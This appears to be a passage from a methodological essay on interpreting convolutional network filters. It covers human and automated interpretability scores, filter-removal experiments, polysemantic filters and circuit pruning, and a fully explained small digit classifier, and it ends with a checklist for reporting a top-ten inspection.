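Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much people learn about a unit from its images. They drew 767 units at random from nine image networks. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. About 30 people judged each unit.

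With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time. They did worse with synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Larger networks and training sets brought no general improvement, and GoogLeNet, the original Inception, did at least as well as the most recent networks.

The researchers deliberately made the task easy by also taking the two new images from the extremes. In two of the networks, they repeated it with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. The units that people understood best on the easy task weren't reliably the ones they understood on the harder versions.

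The harder task would be unfair if a unit behaved differently at moderate activations than at high ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This makes such a difference less likely, though a smooth distribution can still contain several kinds of images.

Moderate activations can matter more to the output than strong ones. Suppose a filter outputs 10 on 1% of images, 2 on another 30%, and 0 on the rest, and later layers respond linearly. The strong activations add 0.1 to its average output and the moderate ones add 0.6. Someone who views only the images with the strongest activations would see the images responsible for just one seventh of the filter's total contribution.

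Testing people is expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced them with a program that judges how similar two images look. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the new images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between an image and a set of examples. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

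$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and $\alpha$ is a constant chosen to match human scores. If the four similarities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, in that order, the bracket equals 0.4 and the program favours the right image. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The automated scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ones. Each human score comes from about 30 answers, and the resulting uncertainty limits the achievable correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted.

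They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less understandable units. In a ResNet-50 that they followed through training, the score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then similarly declined as accuracy rose. The units scored above chance even before training, apparently because many responded to colour. An inspector can therefore find a recognisable pattern in a filter before training has given it any role.

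Neither study measured influence, so neither shows whether influential filters are easier to understand. The nearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who measured how closely the image area that activates each filter matches the area people had labelled with one of 1,198 visual concepts. Removing filters with a closer match did less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-hit class. They found the same pattern for class selectivity, which had a stronger link with damage to the worst-hit class. Matching a labelled concept also isn't quite the same as being understandable to people.

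A direct comparison would require little work, because the human scores are public. Removing the 84 units tested in a typical network one at a time, and running the network on 50,000 images after each removal, would take about 4.2 million forward passes, or 70 minutes at 1,000 images a second. One could then correlate the damage from removing each unit with its human score.

### Why the inspector shouldn't know the ranks

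If random filters also look meaningful, a meaningful-looking top ten doesn't show that the ranking found anything special. The remedy is to mix the ten with other filters and hide which is which.

1. For each filter on the list, pick one random filter and one low-ranked filter from the same layer. Matching by layer matters because understandability varies with depth.
2. Leave out filters whose output never changes, since an inspector would spot them at once. Some networks have many: in 22 of the 835 networks, they made up more than 5% of the units.
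3. Shuffle all 30, give them new numbers, and show them in the same format without scores or original filter numbers.
4. Have the inspector describe each filter, or state that it has no clear pattern, and write predictions for it.
5. Reveal the ranks only after someone has tested the predictions.

With ten filters in each group, only large differences are convincing. Suppose the inspector's descriptions pass their tests for nine of the top ten filters. If eight of the ten random filters also pass, a gap at least this large in favour of the top ten would arise by chance half the time. If only three random filters pass, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

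A second blind test would help check the claim that a filter's images explain its effect on the classes. Zhou and colleagues displayed each filter's strongest images alongside the classes that its removal damaged most. For a waterfall filter, these were waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, which is persuasive. For a filter that detects trade signs on a white background, they were ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Those objects often carry lettering, but a reader who already knows the answer could probably explain many other classes too. Some classes also improved slightly after a filter was removed, but Zhou and colleagues judged them unrelated to the filter and didn't discuss them in detail.

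One can remove this freedom by giving another person the ten descriptions and a shuffled set of the ten lists of damaged classes, and asking them to match each description to a list. Random matching gets one right on average, and four or more about 2% of the time. Seven correct matches would show that the descriptions carry information about the effects.

### Removing filters in three orders

One can also test a ranking as a whole by removing filters from the top, from the bottom and in random order. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, did this with a ranking based on where filters carry image detail. The method works backwards through the network to reconstruct a picture from each filter's feature map. Shu took one photograph of a Birman cat and gave each filter $i$ the score

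$$\text{ECR}_i = \frac{\text{energy of its reconstruction on the tail}}{\text{energy of its whole reconstruction}}$$

where energy is the sum of squared pixel values. Shu then removed filters in the three orders and measured the network's probability for "Birman" on all the Birman test images.

| Order of removal | Probability of "Birman" with 70% of filters removed |
|---|---|
| Highest tail score first | 0.61 |
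| Random (50 runs) | 0.83 |
| Lowest tail score first | 0.88 |

Of the 0.27 gap between the two non-random orders, 0.22 lies below the random result. So removing the tail filters did far more harm than removing random ones, while removing filters that respond little to the tail did only slightly less. The ranking from one photograph also held for the rest of the class.

The experiment covers one breed and one region, without a comparison region. Removing filters that concentrate on the cat's ears, or even on the carpet, might do equal damage, in which case the tail wouldn't be special. The experiment also provides little evidence about ten filters, since removing 70% of filters leaves a very different network.

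Shu didn't rank the filters by influence, so removing them tested the ranking independently. If the ranking came from ablation scores, removing filters in that order partly repeats the original measurement, and only using new images and removing the filters together add information. The earlier comparison of the top ten with a random ten is more convincing with 50 random sets. If the top filters were no different from random ones, there would be only about a 2% chance that removing them did more damage than removing every one of the 50 random sets did individually.

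### When one filter detects several things

Some filters respond strongly to seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Hamblin and colleagues found an AlexNet filter that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. No single phrase describes the filter well, unless the two kinds of image share a feature that people overlook.

To find out, they used a pruning method that isolates the part of the network one filter depends on. It prunes individual connections between filters, the slices $K_i^{(j)}$ from the first section.

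1. Choose the target filter's output, not a class score, as the quantity of interest.
2. Score every earlier connection by the average size of its gradient × activation, using the map that the connection adds to the next layer.
3. Keep the highest-scoring connections and set the rest to zero, without retraining.
4. Check how closely the filter's activations in the reduced network match the original ones.

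The result is a circuit for that filter. For one filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, 13 of the 12,864 earlier connections were enough to produce activations closely correlated with the original ones on 2,000 images. The strongest path through these connections detected a magenta dot slightly to the right of centre, although a synthetic image of the input that most activates the filter suggested something more complicated. Not every filter can be reduced this far, and the activations of some changed quickly as connections were removed.

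For the terrier and metal filter, Hamblin and colleagues ran the method once with terrier images and once with metal ones, producing two circuits. As they removed connections, each circuit's response to the other kind of image broke down sooner than its response to its own kind. This suggests that a shared feature doesn't explain both responses, because either circuit should then have worked for both kinds of image. The two circuits used much the same connections in the first layer but different ones in later layers.

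As a control, they divided the mixed images into two random halves and built a circuit from each. These circuits overlapped heavily and worked equally well on both halves, so the difference between the terrier and metal circuits came from the images' content, not from the pruning. At least for this filter, "terriers or metal cylinders" describes two computations that both activate it.

A circuit like this explains how the network produces the filter's output, but not what later layers do with that output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* works from the output side, looking for groups of filters that act together.

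The method estimates how much each filter in a layer of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score on each of 50,000 images, using integrated gradients with ten steps and summing over positions. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these contributions from a set of patterns, called modes, using only a few per image. Each mode assigns a weight to every filter. A filter can belong to several modes, so the terrier-and-metal filter could appear in one mode for terriers and another for metal objects.

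The autoencoder received no class labels, yet its modes corresponded to classes more closely than single filters did. The researchers took the two modes that correlated best with the class "black widow", a spider, and removed the filters with the largest weights. Removing 2% of the filters greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but barely affected other classes. When they kept only the selected filters, the network could recognise black widows accurately but not other classes. Across all 1,000 classes, modes built from contributions identified the necessary filters more efficiently than modes built from activations.

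The researchers chose the modes and measured the damage on the same ImageNet validation set, so using separate images would make the test stricter. Any errors in the contribution estimates also carry over into the modes. Still, the results support ranking groups of filters when single filters have no clear description, which fits the earlier argument for removing similar filters together.

### A small network explained in full

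A public challenge from 2023, since solved, shows how an explanation of a whole computation can go beyond a list of its parts. Participants had to find the secret rule that a small convolutional network uses to sort handwritten digits into two classes. They had the network, the digit images without their labels, and some hints, including a picture of a 1.

The team that solved it studied the 200 units just before the output as a group, rather than ranking units one by one. Their quantity of interest was the difference between the two class scores. Two directions captured about 90% of the variation among these units. Plotted along these directions, the images formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along both arms.

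Synthetic images of what activates each unit showed many 1s and many inverted 1s, with light and dark swapped. The team then put the clue picture and its inverse through the network, and they landed far out on opposite arms. This suggested a rule in which the network measures how closely an image resembles the clue:

$$S = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \text{image} \times (\text{clue} - 0.5)$$

The rule assigns an image to class 0 if $S$ lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 if it lies outside that range. It agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

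That agreement didn't establish that the network works this way inside, so the team also tested the units. They had identified 48 that detect a 1, 31 that detect an inverted 1, and 121 that appeared to do nothing. Setting the detectors to zero failed as a test because the inverted-1 detectors lower the score difference when they detect nothing. Zeroing them removed this effect and pushed almost every image into class 1.

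Replacing each unit's value with its lowest value in the dataset worked better. On images that resembled an inverted 1, removing the 31 inverted-1 detectors reduced agreement with the labels to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Removing the other 48 had almost no effect. On images that resembled a 1, the reverse happened.

In the final test, they replaced the values of all 200 units at once. Each unit's new value came from another image on which, according to the explanation, the unit should behave the same way. For example, a 1-detector that should be inactive got its value from another image that doesn't resemble a 1. 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same, so the explanation accounts for most but not all of its behaviour. The person who set the challenge confirmed the labelling rule.

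A top-ten list would probably have worked badly here, because 48 units detect much the same thing and removing any one of them should have little effect. The ten highest could also all have come from one group, in which case an inspector would have found the 1s and missed the other half of the rule. The network is tiny and its rule is simple, so the same approach may not work on a large image classifier. The order of work still applies. The team first formed an explanation of the whole output, then used it to predict the effects of particular changes, and revised the experiment when zero turned out to be a poor replacement.

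### What a report of an inspection should state

Readers can judge a top-ten inspection only if they can see the choices behind it and the results that went against it. The report should give:

- the network, the layers and the number of filters in the ranking,
- the score's formula, including the output, the images, the way of averaging and any replacement or baseline value,
- the reason for stopping at ten, with each filter's rank interval and its score on a second set of images,
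- the images that the inspector viewed, at which levels of activation, and how many,
- whether the inspector knew the ranks, and how the random and low-ranked filters did on the same tests,
- all ten descriptions, including "no clear pattern" and "several unrelated things",
- the predictions written before testing, with the failures as well as the successes,
- every class that changed noticeably when a filter was missing, including those that improved,
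- the damage from removing the ten together, beside the damage from random sets of ten,
- the share of the network's behaviour that the explanation doesn't cover.
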